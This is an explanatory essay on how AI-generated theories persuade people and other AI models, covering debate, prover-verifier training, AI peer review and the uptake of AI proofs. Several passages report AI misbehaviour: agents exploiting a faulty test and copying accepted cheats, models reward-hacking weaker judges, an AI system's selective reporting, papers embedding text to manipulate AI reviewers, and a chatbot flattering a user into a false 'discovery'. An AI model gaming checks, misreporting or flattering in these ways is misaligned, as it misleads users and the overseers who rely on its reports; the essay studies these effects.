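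Suppose a problem says that Tom has 12 apples, twice as many as Ann. An early sneaky solution might contain several obvious errors. A later one might say that Ann has 2 × 12 = 24 apples and do the remaining arithmetic correctly. To keep its advantage, the helpful role has to write solutions in a form that lets a verifier catch even this kind of error.

The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds, and people also became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful solutions. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to spot, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

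Training the model to write checkable solutions made it less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They avoided the loss by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. In their own tests with smaller models, this kept accuracy at 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for the original method. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

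This is the most direct attempt to make persuasiveness depend on truth, because the training penalises a style that works equally well for right and wrong answers. Its main limit is that it needs many problems with known answers. A model trained this way might also write clearer arguments about quantum gravity, but no experiment has yet shown that the skill transfers. Even a clear argument needs a competent reader. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the mathematical theory behind such methods assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, whereas a person may get a check wrong even when told what to do.

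### Two AIs before a judge

A reader who can't find the flaw in an argument may still recognise it when someone else points it out. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so debate should favour the truth if false claims are harder to defend than to refute.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life", in three short turns each. The share of human judges who chose the correct one of two statements rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions, accuracy did not improve. An earlier study, *AI Debate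 Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, where debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9% and a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

So the format matters, but the verdicts were still weak evidence of a statement's truth. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time is about 1.4 times as likely to favour a statement if it is true as if it is false (0.576 against 0.424). Groups that combined their answers by weighted voting were right 65.3% of the time, which raises the ratio to about 1.9. These judges were not experts and read only a few hundred words, so specialists with more time would presumably do better.

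One of the two statements was also always true. If only one new theory in 100 is right, both theories in a debate will usually be wrong, and the judge can at best pick the less bad one. It would be more useful to have one AI propose a theory and another try to refute it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested that arrangement on programming problems and logic puzzles, with weaker AI models as judges. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct answer, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. A single independent critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no difference. Anyone with an explanation from an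 AI could therefore ask another capable model to criticise it, then check the objections.

Engineers can also use debate during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems, using a weaker model to judge which solutions to reward. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when a program rewarded it for correct answers.

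The critic needed a word limit, though. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Kenton and colleagues think training by debate will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless someone restricts the players. Their limit of up to 150 words worked, but it can prevent a critic from explaining a complicated objection properly.

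Debate can expose a contradiction, a calculation error or an experiment that one side forgot to mention, but it can't produce new observations. It therefore can't decide between theories that predict the same result for every experiment anyone can do.

### Rules on manipulation

Regulators and developers treat persuasion mainly as a possible source of large-scale harm. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists "harmful manipulation" among four risks that signatories have to assess for their most advanced models. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. The concern about manipulation is the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, especially when aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

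In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, which deals with severe risks, and left it to other policies such as its rules on political campaigning. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

If a model persuaded a few hundred physicists of a wrong theory without anyone intending to mislead them, this would probably not count as harmful manipulation under any of these policies, so physicists would have to find the mistake themselves.

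## How AIs persuade other AIs

Other AIs may be the first to judge an AI's explanation, and if it doesn't persuade them, it may never reach a person. In systems such as Co-Scientist, other agents criticise and rank hypotheses before a scientist sees them, and some conferences now use language models to review papers.

### What changes when a model changes its mind

A language model calculates its next words from the text in front of it and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted. An argument from another AI changes only the text. Suppose a model gives a new theory of dark matter a 30% chance of being right, reads another model's argument for it, and then gives it 60%. Its parameters haven't changed, so in a new conversation without the argument it will say about 30% again.

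A conclusion can pass from one model to others through messages, shared files or memory, and training. A message's effect normally ends with the conversation. Agents on long projects often keep notes, so an agent that opens the notes a week later will read the conclusion even if it never exchanged a message with the agent that wrote it. If developers train a new model on text that contains the conclusion, the training changes the model's parameters, and the model may repeat the conclusion even when it isn't in the prompt. Hla's model of pre-1900 physics could have learned modern ideas this way from the modern models that helped train it.

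### Arguments in a network

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tested the first route in a simulated social network, where agents could post, comment, repost and like. The researchers copied the connections from five real Twitter networks of 18 to 42 accounts. They told one agent to argue for a policy statement and, in half of the runs, a second agent to argue against it. Each run lasted ten rounds, and all its agents used the same model.

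After every round, the other agents answered a question about the policy with seven options, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each option, which let them detect small shifts that left its top answer unchanged. They scored the options from 0 to 1 in equal steps and averaged the scores, weighted by probability. An agent split evenly between the fourth option (0.5) and the fifth (0.67) therefore scores 0.58.

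Beliefs generally moved towards the persuader's side when there was only one, but with two competing persuaders they ended much closer to the opinion that the model gives without any conversation. Each post that an agent saw directly from one of the two persuaders was associated with a shift of less than 0.01, but an agent saw about 50 from each side, and these added up to between 0.16 and 0.32. Influence also spread through agents that had not been told to persuade, though the posts they passed on usually had about a tenth of the effect of posts seen directly from a persuader. Agents explicitly announced a change of mind in only 0.18% of their messages.

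These results are only a rough guide to how models judge arguments. The researchers gave each agent a description of its own current stance, so they partly measured how well a model plays a role. The models were also from 2024 and 2025, and policy statements have no agreed right answer.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that spread through both messages and files. In one experiment, two agents talked and then lost everything except what they had saved. Each agent that had adopted the idea then talked to a new agent. Some ideas survived ten such meetings, but many changed because each agent retold the idea in its own words. One began as a claim that AIs depend on American technology and ended as a claim that they depend on a common type of computer hardware, yet it spread just as well after losing its original point.

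A scientific theory could lose its conditions and exceptions in the same way, and the evidence might no longer support the version that reaches the hundredth agent. However, the researchers had selected these ideas for their ability to spread, and a brief warning in the agents' instructions almost completely stopped them from spreading.

### The source and the argument

In the game Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves and the others, the villagers, try to identify them through discussion. For *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models play 200 games and picked out 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. They then showed each message to 29 open models, testing some both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 40 versions. Each model saw the game as a player on the villagers' side and rated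 how much the message changed its suspicions, from −3 to +3.

When a model already trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the accused rose by an average of 0.94 points if the accuser was a villager and 0.96 if the accuser was a wolf. This is not necessarily a mistake, since the model couldn't see which team the accuser was on. But true and false accusations from trusted players also had similarly large effects, so a model's being persuaded by an accusation was almost no evidence that the accusation was true.

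Larger models made better use of distrust. When a wolf they already suspected accused someone, models with at least 30 billion parameters became slightly less suspicious of the accused. In a preliminary test of six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, suspicion of the accused fell more, by about half a point. These six models still followed accusers they trusted, but less than the open models did.

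A label such as "domain experts" can create this kind of trust. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked four models yes-or-no questions and added a line such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." The line included no reasons, and its answer was right only half the time. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when the line was wrong.

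| Type of question | Nine experts | Nine other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong with no added line, so adding the opinion of nine other models raised their error rate only slightly. In a second experiment, an expert and a language model gave opposite answers. The models seldom changed their own answers, but when they did, 81% to 95% of the changes were towards the expert's answer, depending on the type of question. When a friend replaced the expert, most of the changes were towards the language model's answer.

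*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that models followed wrong answers more often, and with more confidence, as the claimed expertise of the source rose. Deferring to real experts is sensible, but the only evidence of expertise here was a claim in the prompt. Models trained to reason step by step were about as susceptible. Models are less consistent in preferring people to machines. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), older models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but tended to choose the algorithm when they had to bet on one of the two.

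An AI might therefore persuade other models more effectively by attributing its theory to a panel of physicists than by improving the argument.

### When cheating spreads

Agents also copy one another's methods. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests accepted only a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it. Vaid told the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer.

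When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. The other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

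Vaid then varied the record of the same cheat. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them cheated too. Agents apparently took acceptance as permission, but they could learn how to pass the test even from a rejected cheat.

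The habit of cheating mostly disappeared when the conversation was not carried over. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Vaid points out that it is still unknown whether an accepted cheat could have a lasting effect by entering a shared memory or a training set.

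Research has faulty tests too, such as a benchmark that gives a method a higher score for having seen the answers. If an agent exploits such a flaw in a paper and a conference accepts it, agents that read the paper may learn to exploit the flaw as well as learning the theory.

### AI reviewers of research papers

AI models already judge scientific claims in large numbers in peer review. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Detection software had classified 21% of them as written entirely by AI.

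The evidence on whether AI reviewers agree with human ones is mixed. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between AI and human scores (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers. But *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which used a different measure and 504 papers from the same conference, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human reviewers slightly better than the human reviewers agreed with each other. Models seem to have more trouble recognising the very best work. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), human reviewers scored the papers chosen for talks above those chosen for posters, but none of the three models did.

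Agreement on scores is a poor measure of how good the criticisms are. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours checking 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. A criticism passed if it was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. GPT-5.2 made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but its correct ones were more often significant and well supported. So an AI reviewer can be a useful critic of a new theory, even if its overall score isn't reliable.

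Several studies have looked for favouritism towards AI-written papers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites one finding that AI reviewers rate such papers higher than human-written ones, and another that AI judges prefer answers labelled as written by a person to those labelled as written by a language model. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found that reviewers who used AI gave human-written papers 0.25 points more than other reviewers did, and gave AI-assisted papers 0.63 points more. Most of this difference probably isn't favouritism, because reviews written with AI were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. Among accepted papers, the extra leniency towards AI-assisted work was too small to distinguish from chance.

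There is stronger evidence that AI reviewers respond to confident writing. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write a confident version and a cautious version of each of their 504 papers, with the same methods and results. All six AI reviewers preferred the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious one higher for 6%. For 21% of papers, it scored only the confident version high enough for acceptance.

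Adding cautious phrases to a confident paper lowered its score with all three models tested, while removing emphatic words made much less difference. *When AI reviews science* (2026) found the same pattern. It also found that AI reviewers scored the same paper higher when it was attributed to a leading laboratory than to a small team.

A reviewer could reasonably take a cautious phrase as a sign that the authors have doubts, and the cautious versions contained about nine times as many such phrases as the originals. Still, this preference is a problem for new theories, because an honest author has more to be cautious about when a theory is new. AI reviewers may also give novelty less weight than people do. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which people tended to select proposals that human reviewers had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o didn't.

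### Agents4Science

In October 2025 researchers from Stanford and the company Together AI held Agents4Science, a conference where AIs were both the main authors and the first reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 253 complete papers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored every paper from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to human experts, and the organisers accepted 48.

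With the same instructions, GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.23. On the papers that people also reviewed, GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by 0.91 points on average and Gemini's by 2.73, about half the length of the scale. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the positive results.

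The AI reviewers also found real faults. For example, they noticed that one paper named one gene as its main result in the abstract and a different one elsewhere. An automatic check flagged at least one possibly invented reference in 56% of the submissions. Two papers contained text meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers rejected both.

People reviewed only the papers that the models had scored highly, so the conference's results don't reveal how many good papers the models rejected. The models would be most likely to reject a good paper if it proposed an unfamiliar theory.

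### When a group corrects an error

Suppose 11 AI reviewers each have a 70% chance of judging a theory correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

Language models are probably closer to the second case than human reviewers are, because developers train them on much of the same text and in similar ways. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers of the same paper raised similar points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two people. Each AI could make at most five criticisms, which may have led them to the most obvious ones. The study didn't test whether shared training caused the overlap. The high correlation between AI reviewers' scores also suggests that their mistakes are not independent.

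Independence doesn't help if each model is more likely to be wrong than right. If a true theory conflicts with most of the models' training data, each might have only a 40% chance of accepting it. A majority of 11 independent reviewers would then accept it about 25% of the time. The policy experiment suggests that arguing may not solve this, since agents exposed to opposing persuaders stayed close to the opinion they had from training. This tendency would protect a group from many false theories, but it would also make the group slow to accept a true one that contradicted the textbooks.

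Groups do better when one member points out something specific that the others can check. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected. A message naming the faulty test and the rule against cheating cut this to 12, and a second message cut it to 2. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the record hadn't labelled it. Objecting to a theory may similarly do more good before other agents start building on it.

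### True and false theories

None of these studies tested whether a true but unfamiliar theory spreads among models better than a false one. They used policies, accusations in a game, short questions with known answers, and a way to cheat on a test. The studies of reviewers mostly compared models' opinions of a paper with human opinions, which can also be wrong. None of the studies followed a theory from one model's output into another model's training, where it would have the most lasting effect.

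Researchers could run such a test in an invented world like ARIA's. They could give one agent a true theory of the world in some runs and a false theory that fits the same early observations in others. The agent would argue for its theory, and the researchers would count how many other agents adopted it. Some groups would be able to run their own experiments and others could only exchange messages, which would separate the effect of evidence from that of argument. As with human listeners, the agents' agreement would be evidence for a theory only if true theories spread better than false ones.

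## How scientists come to understand and accept an AI's idea

AI agents can adopt a theory within minutes of reading about it, but a scientific field usually takes years because its members have to understand the theory, compare it with competing theories and find it useful in their own work.

### How a field takes up an idea

In 1912 the meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. This explained the matching fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists instead supposed that land bridges had connected the continents and then sunk, partly because nobody could name a force strong enough to move a continent. By the 1960s, ships surveying the sea floor had found stripes of magnetised rock in mirror-image patterns on either side of the mid-ocean ridges. New rock forming at the ridges and moving outwards would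 explain this pattern, but the land-bridge theory did not predict it. Other groups found the same pattern at other ridges, and geologists began to use the theory of moving continents to explain earthquakes and volcanoes.

Peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a journal publishes it, was unreliable in this case. In 1963 two journals rejected Lawrence Morley's paper explaining the magnetic stripes on the seafloor, and Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews published the same explanation that year.

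In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", working out the consequences of a theory they share. They treat a failed prediction as a puzzle or a mistake. If enough failures accumulate, the field enters a crisis in which people propose rival theories, and a revolution follows if one of them wins. The physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams once wrote that they saw "no mechanism" by which machines could create such a revolution. In *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (2024), Kaiser, Wu and colleagues tried to describe one. If Kuhn is right, timing would also matter, since scientists who are content with their theory have little reason to study a replacement, whether a person or an AI proposed it.

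Acceptance also depends on who leads the field. Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a similar idea by tracking areas of the life sciences after an eminent researcher died prematurely. The researcher's collaborators published less in the area, while other scientists published more. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 452 such deaths, the increase was 8.6%. The non-collaborators' papers drew on different earlier research and were more likely than usual to become highly cited. Citations measure use rather than truth, but the result suggests that useful ideas had not been reaching these areas while the eminent researcher was alive.

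An AI is an outsider in that it has no former students or collaborators in the field to defend its theory, although it may have a wealthy company behind it.

Reputation and persuasion matter most when experiments can't show which theory is right. The physics blog 4gravitons describes quantum gravity as "a question of which bullets you're willing to bite" rather than of technical skill, and concludes that if AI ever settles the question, it will do so partly by being extraordinarily persuasive. That may be too pessimistic, because a new theory could predict something measurable that its rivals don't.

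### Trusting a result without following it

In *AI's black box problem*, a July 2026 article for Physics World, Malone asked whether science is entering an era of discoveries without understanding. Particle physicists have relied on machine learning for years. Without it, they would have needed 15% to 125% more data to reach the same sensitivity in the search for the Higgs boson. David Sutherland, a theoretical physicist at the University of Glasgow, told Malone that he cares more about being able to reproduce a model's output than about being able to interpret its inner workings.

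Physicists came to trust these tools by checking them repeatedly. Smidt (2026), in *Physics Is Different*, explains that experimenters usually show that a new method works on old or simulated data before they use it on a running detector. At the Large Hadron Collider, programs discard most collisions within microseconds, so the experiments also store a small random sample that the programs did not select, in case the selection has a hidden bias. Before announcing a new particle, physicists require a signal so strong that chance would produce one at least as strong less than once in a million tries.

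This is a good way to accept an instrument, because a physicist can use a reliable detector without knowing how every part works. It works less well for explanations, which people have to apply to new cases themselves.

Kaiser and colleagues therefore want machine theorists whose output people can understand. They call a theory intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Newton's theory of gravity is intelligible because anyone who knows it can see that planets would circle a heavier sun faster. The 17-parameter psychological model that Auto-Psych produced would be less intelligible.

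By this standard, an AI has to share concepts with its readers and connect those concepts to things people can measure. Kaiser and colleagues see no reason to also require a look inside the machine, since scientists don't submit measurements of their brain activity with their papers. The AI can introduce a new concept only by relating it to old ones, as Einstein did when he built space-time from the existing ideas of space and time and the mathematics of curved surfaces. How intelligible a theory is therefore depends partly on its readers, and scientists can learn to follow one that baffled them at first.

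### Reading the proofs of 2026

Mathematicians have had to make sense of AI's ideas on a large scale since 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 372 results at once. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture. She found the paper on it impossible to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without saying why that work applied, and it replaced the codes specialists knew with a strange new one, built recursively. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model what one component of the proof achieved, it assembled the answer from claims scattered through the paper.

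In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports recognising a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two very different problems. Henry Wilton expects that checking and digesting the results he cares about will take months, and says the write-ups vary wildly in quality. He also objects that OpenAI did not submit the papers to journals or disclose how often its attempts had failed.

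Understanding a proof takes more than finding it clear, since a proof that seems clear to an expert can still be wrong. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits what quantum computers can do. Aaronson, in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, called the 19-page proof approachable and clear and said it contained all the concepts he expected it to need, but it turned out to be wrong.

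The 2026 AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), came with a Lean certificate. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the proof was then read by Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, four specialists who had proved a special case of the conjecture in August. They sent comments to PSI and wrote a shorter exposition for other experts. They said the proof extends several existing lines of research and combines them in "a rather magical way".

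Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, admitted that he did not yet understand the proof of his own conjecture. He believed it because it had been verified in Lean and experts had gone through it. Henry Yuen was in a similar position when OpenAI solved one of his favourite problems in quantum information. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumed the proof was correct because a Lean version had been reported.

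Aaronson's two reasons matter in different ways. The certificate is much better evidence that the theorem is true than the clarity of the 2019 paper was, but only the specialists could turn the proof into ideas that other people can use. They did this within weeks, probably because the proof builds on research they already knew. The Unique Games proof, by contrast, relies on an object that nobody had seen before, and Moshkovitz had spent only an evening with the proof. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". By that measure, most of OpenAI's 372 results were unfinished when they came out.

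### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

An AI may also have useful knowledge that it has never put into words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such knowledge from DeepMind's chess program and teach it to some of the world's best players.

AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing possible continuations. The researchers took a continuation that it preferred and several that it rejected, and searched for a simple pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger throughout the preferred one than in the rejected ones. Each pattern was a candidate concept. To see whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and tested that version on new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.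 They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining candidates because they were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

In one example, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly wasteful detour weakened Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and had the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost.

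Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
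| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant, but they call the study only a proof of concept. If studying had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions, so the players may simply have learned to look for odd moves. The researchers think this is less likely for players who already look for them.

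The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without being told what the concepts were. The researchers themselves had trouble saying what the examples of a concept had in common. Learning this way works in chess because AlphaZero's strength is beyond doubt and a player can test an idea by playing it. But a physicist who had learned to guess an AI's answers about dark matter, and couldn't explain why they were right, would struggle to persuade a sceptical colleague.

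### Feeling that one understands

A reader can also think they understand an idea when they don't. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned that AI tools could leave scientists producing more while understanding less. A researcher who gets accurate predictions or a fluent summary from an AI may overestimate how well they understand the subject. They may also think they are considering every reasonable hypothesis when they are considering only those the tool handles well, or assume that the tool has no point of view.

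Their article makes an argument and reports no experiment, but the first of these illusions is well known from everyday life. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out, step by step, how the devices work.

The same exercise would suit a physicist who has just read an AI's theory. They could close the conversation, write down the mechanism from memory, and work out what it predicts in a case the AI had not mentioned. The exercise matters more when the AI is also the tutor. Moshkovitz could compare Astra's summary with the paper and with decades of her own work, but a newcomer might believe a clear summary even if it includes a claim the paper never makes.

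Conversations with colleagues used to expose some of these gaps. In Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures*, Sarah Demers, who chairs Yale's physics department, recalls that as a student she found it humiliating to keep asking people how things worked, but learned a lot once she admitted she didn't know. She has never used a chatbot. Colleagues tell her that experts find chatbots useful for developing ideas, but she considers this risky for junior researchers, who may not notice when the conversation goes wrong.

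### Papers by an AI before human reviewers

Some AI-written work has gone through ordinary peer review. The Tokyo company Sakana AI developed The AI Scientist, a system that proposes an idea in machine learning, runs the experiments in code and writes the paper. In 2025, with the organisers' agreement, Sakana submitted three papers written by the second version to a workshop at ICLR. People had chosen the broad topic and picked the three papers from a larger set, but had not edited them. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones.

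One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned. It described a failed attempt to help neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways. The workshop had specifically asked for negative results. The other two papers scored too low to be accepted.

This was a modest standard. Sakana estimated that workshops like this one accept 60% to 70% of submissions, compared with 20% to 30% for the main conference, and judged that none of its three papers was good enough for the main conference. At a 65% acceptance rate, about two of the three papers would be expected to get in, so one acceptance is no better than an average author's record. The accepted paper also credited a well-known kind of network to the wrong people. The reviewers saw only the paper, not the full record of what the system had tried, where later auditors found selective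 reporting by the same system.

The acceptance does show that a paper written by an AI could pass for ordinary work in early 2025. Competent prose has since become even weaker evidence that the author is competent. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites an estimate that AI may have helped to write up to 22% of computer science papers by September 2024.

Institutions are responding by holding authors responsible. Malone reports that arXiv, where physicists and mathematicians post their papers, now bans authors for a year if they upload papers with obvious signs of unchecked AI text, such as invented references or leftover chatbot instructions. Demers is leading work on an AI policy for the American Physical Society, expected around spring 2027. She says physicists agree most on the principle that anyone who signs a paper is responsible for its contents and must have some way to validate them.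 These rules should catch careless authors but will do less about careful ones who sincerely believe something false.

### Discoveries that were not real

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto, was one of these believers. As *The New York Times* reported in August 2025, he asked ChatGPT that May to explain pi after his son watched a video about it. He then asked whether mathematics was missing something about how numbers behave over time. The chatbot praised the idea, and together they developed it into a theory they called "chronoarithmics". ChatGPT told him the theory could break the encryption that protects the world's payments and messages, and he wrote to warn security agencies and experts.

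He spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to the chatbot. He asked more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and the chatbot kept assuring him that it was. Hardly any of the experts replied. He finally described the theory to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero, and he stopped believing in the theory.

Training on human approval helps explain the chatbot's behaviour. Suppose a user writes that numbers might change over time, and a person rates two possible replies, one that calls the idea vague and suggests a textbook, and one that calls it a remarkable insight. A rater who isn't a mathematician can't tell which reply is more accurate, and may slightly prefer the warmer one. Even if raters choose the warmer reply only 55% of the time, training pushes the chatbot towards giving that kind of reply every time.

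A long conversation makes this worse, because the model calculates each reply from everything above it. After hundreds of pages celebrating a breakthrough, it is likely to produce more celebration. When the *Times* tested this by giving parts of Brooks's conversation to Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, both continued much as ChatGPT had. Gemini's reply to Brooks himself had been sceptical because that conversation was new. Brooks therefore got a good deal of independent evidence from one question in a new conversation, but almost none from asking ChatGPT "are you sure?" 50 times. These were 2025 models, and later ones may flatter less.

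### Letters from strangers

The former physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons described on Anthropic's science blog how AI had solved a real research problem. Readers then sent in what they considered more impressive breakthroughs, which journals and arXiv's moderators had refused. The blogger replied with a post titled *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong*.

According to the post, scientists are so specialised that only a few people can properly assess any given idea. Those people write the papers on the subject, so anyone who has read the papers knows their names. Someone who sends the idea to a science journalist instead probably hasn't read the papers, and is more likely to have convinced themselves of something nonsensical. The post therefore recommends finding such a specialist first and getting them interested. A journalist would have to consult one anyway,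 and editors won't run the story unless an independent expert speaks well of the result.

This judges the sender rather than the idea, and it will sometimes be wrong. But reading every theory properly is no longer possible. Suppose a physicist has time to study ten unsolicited papers a year. If ten arrive and one is right, the physicist will read it. If AI helps people send 500, the chance of reading the right one falls to 2%. The physicist could once have picked out the papers by people who clearly knew some physics, but a chatbot now makes all 500 look that way, with tidy equations and a full list of references.

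In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, an unknown clerk in Madras, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy a letter full of strange formulas. Other mathematicians had ignored similar letters. Hardy could prove some of the formulas but was baffled by others. He later said those had to be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. That argument would not work now, because a language model can invent any number of strange formulas.

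If Ramanujan were writing to Hardy today, he could attach a proof that the Lean software had verified, and Hardy would only have to check that it proved something interesting. Someone with a new theory of dark matter can't offer anything that can be checked as quickly. They could publish a prediction that rival theories don't make, but an astronomer would still have to decide that testing it was worth the telescope time.
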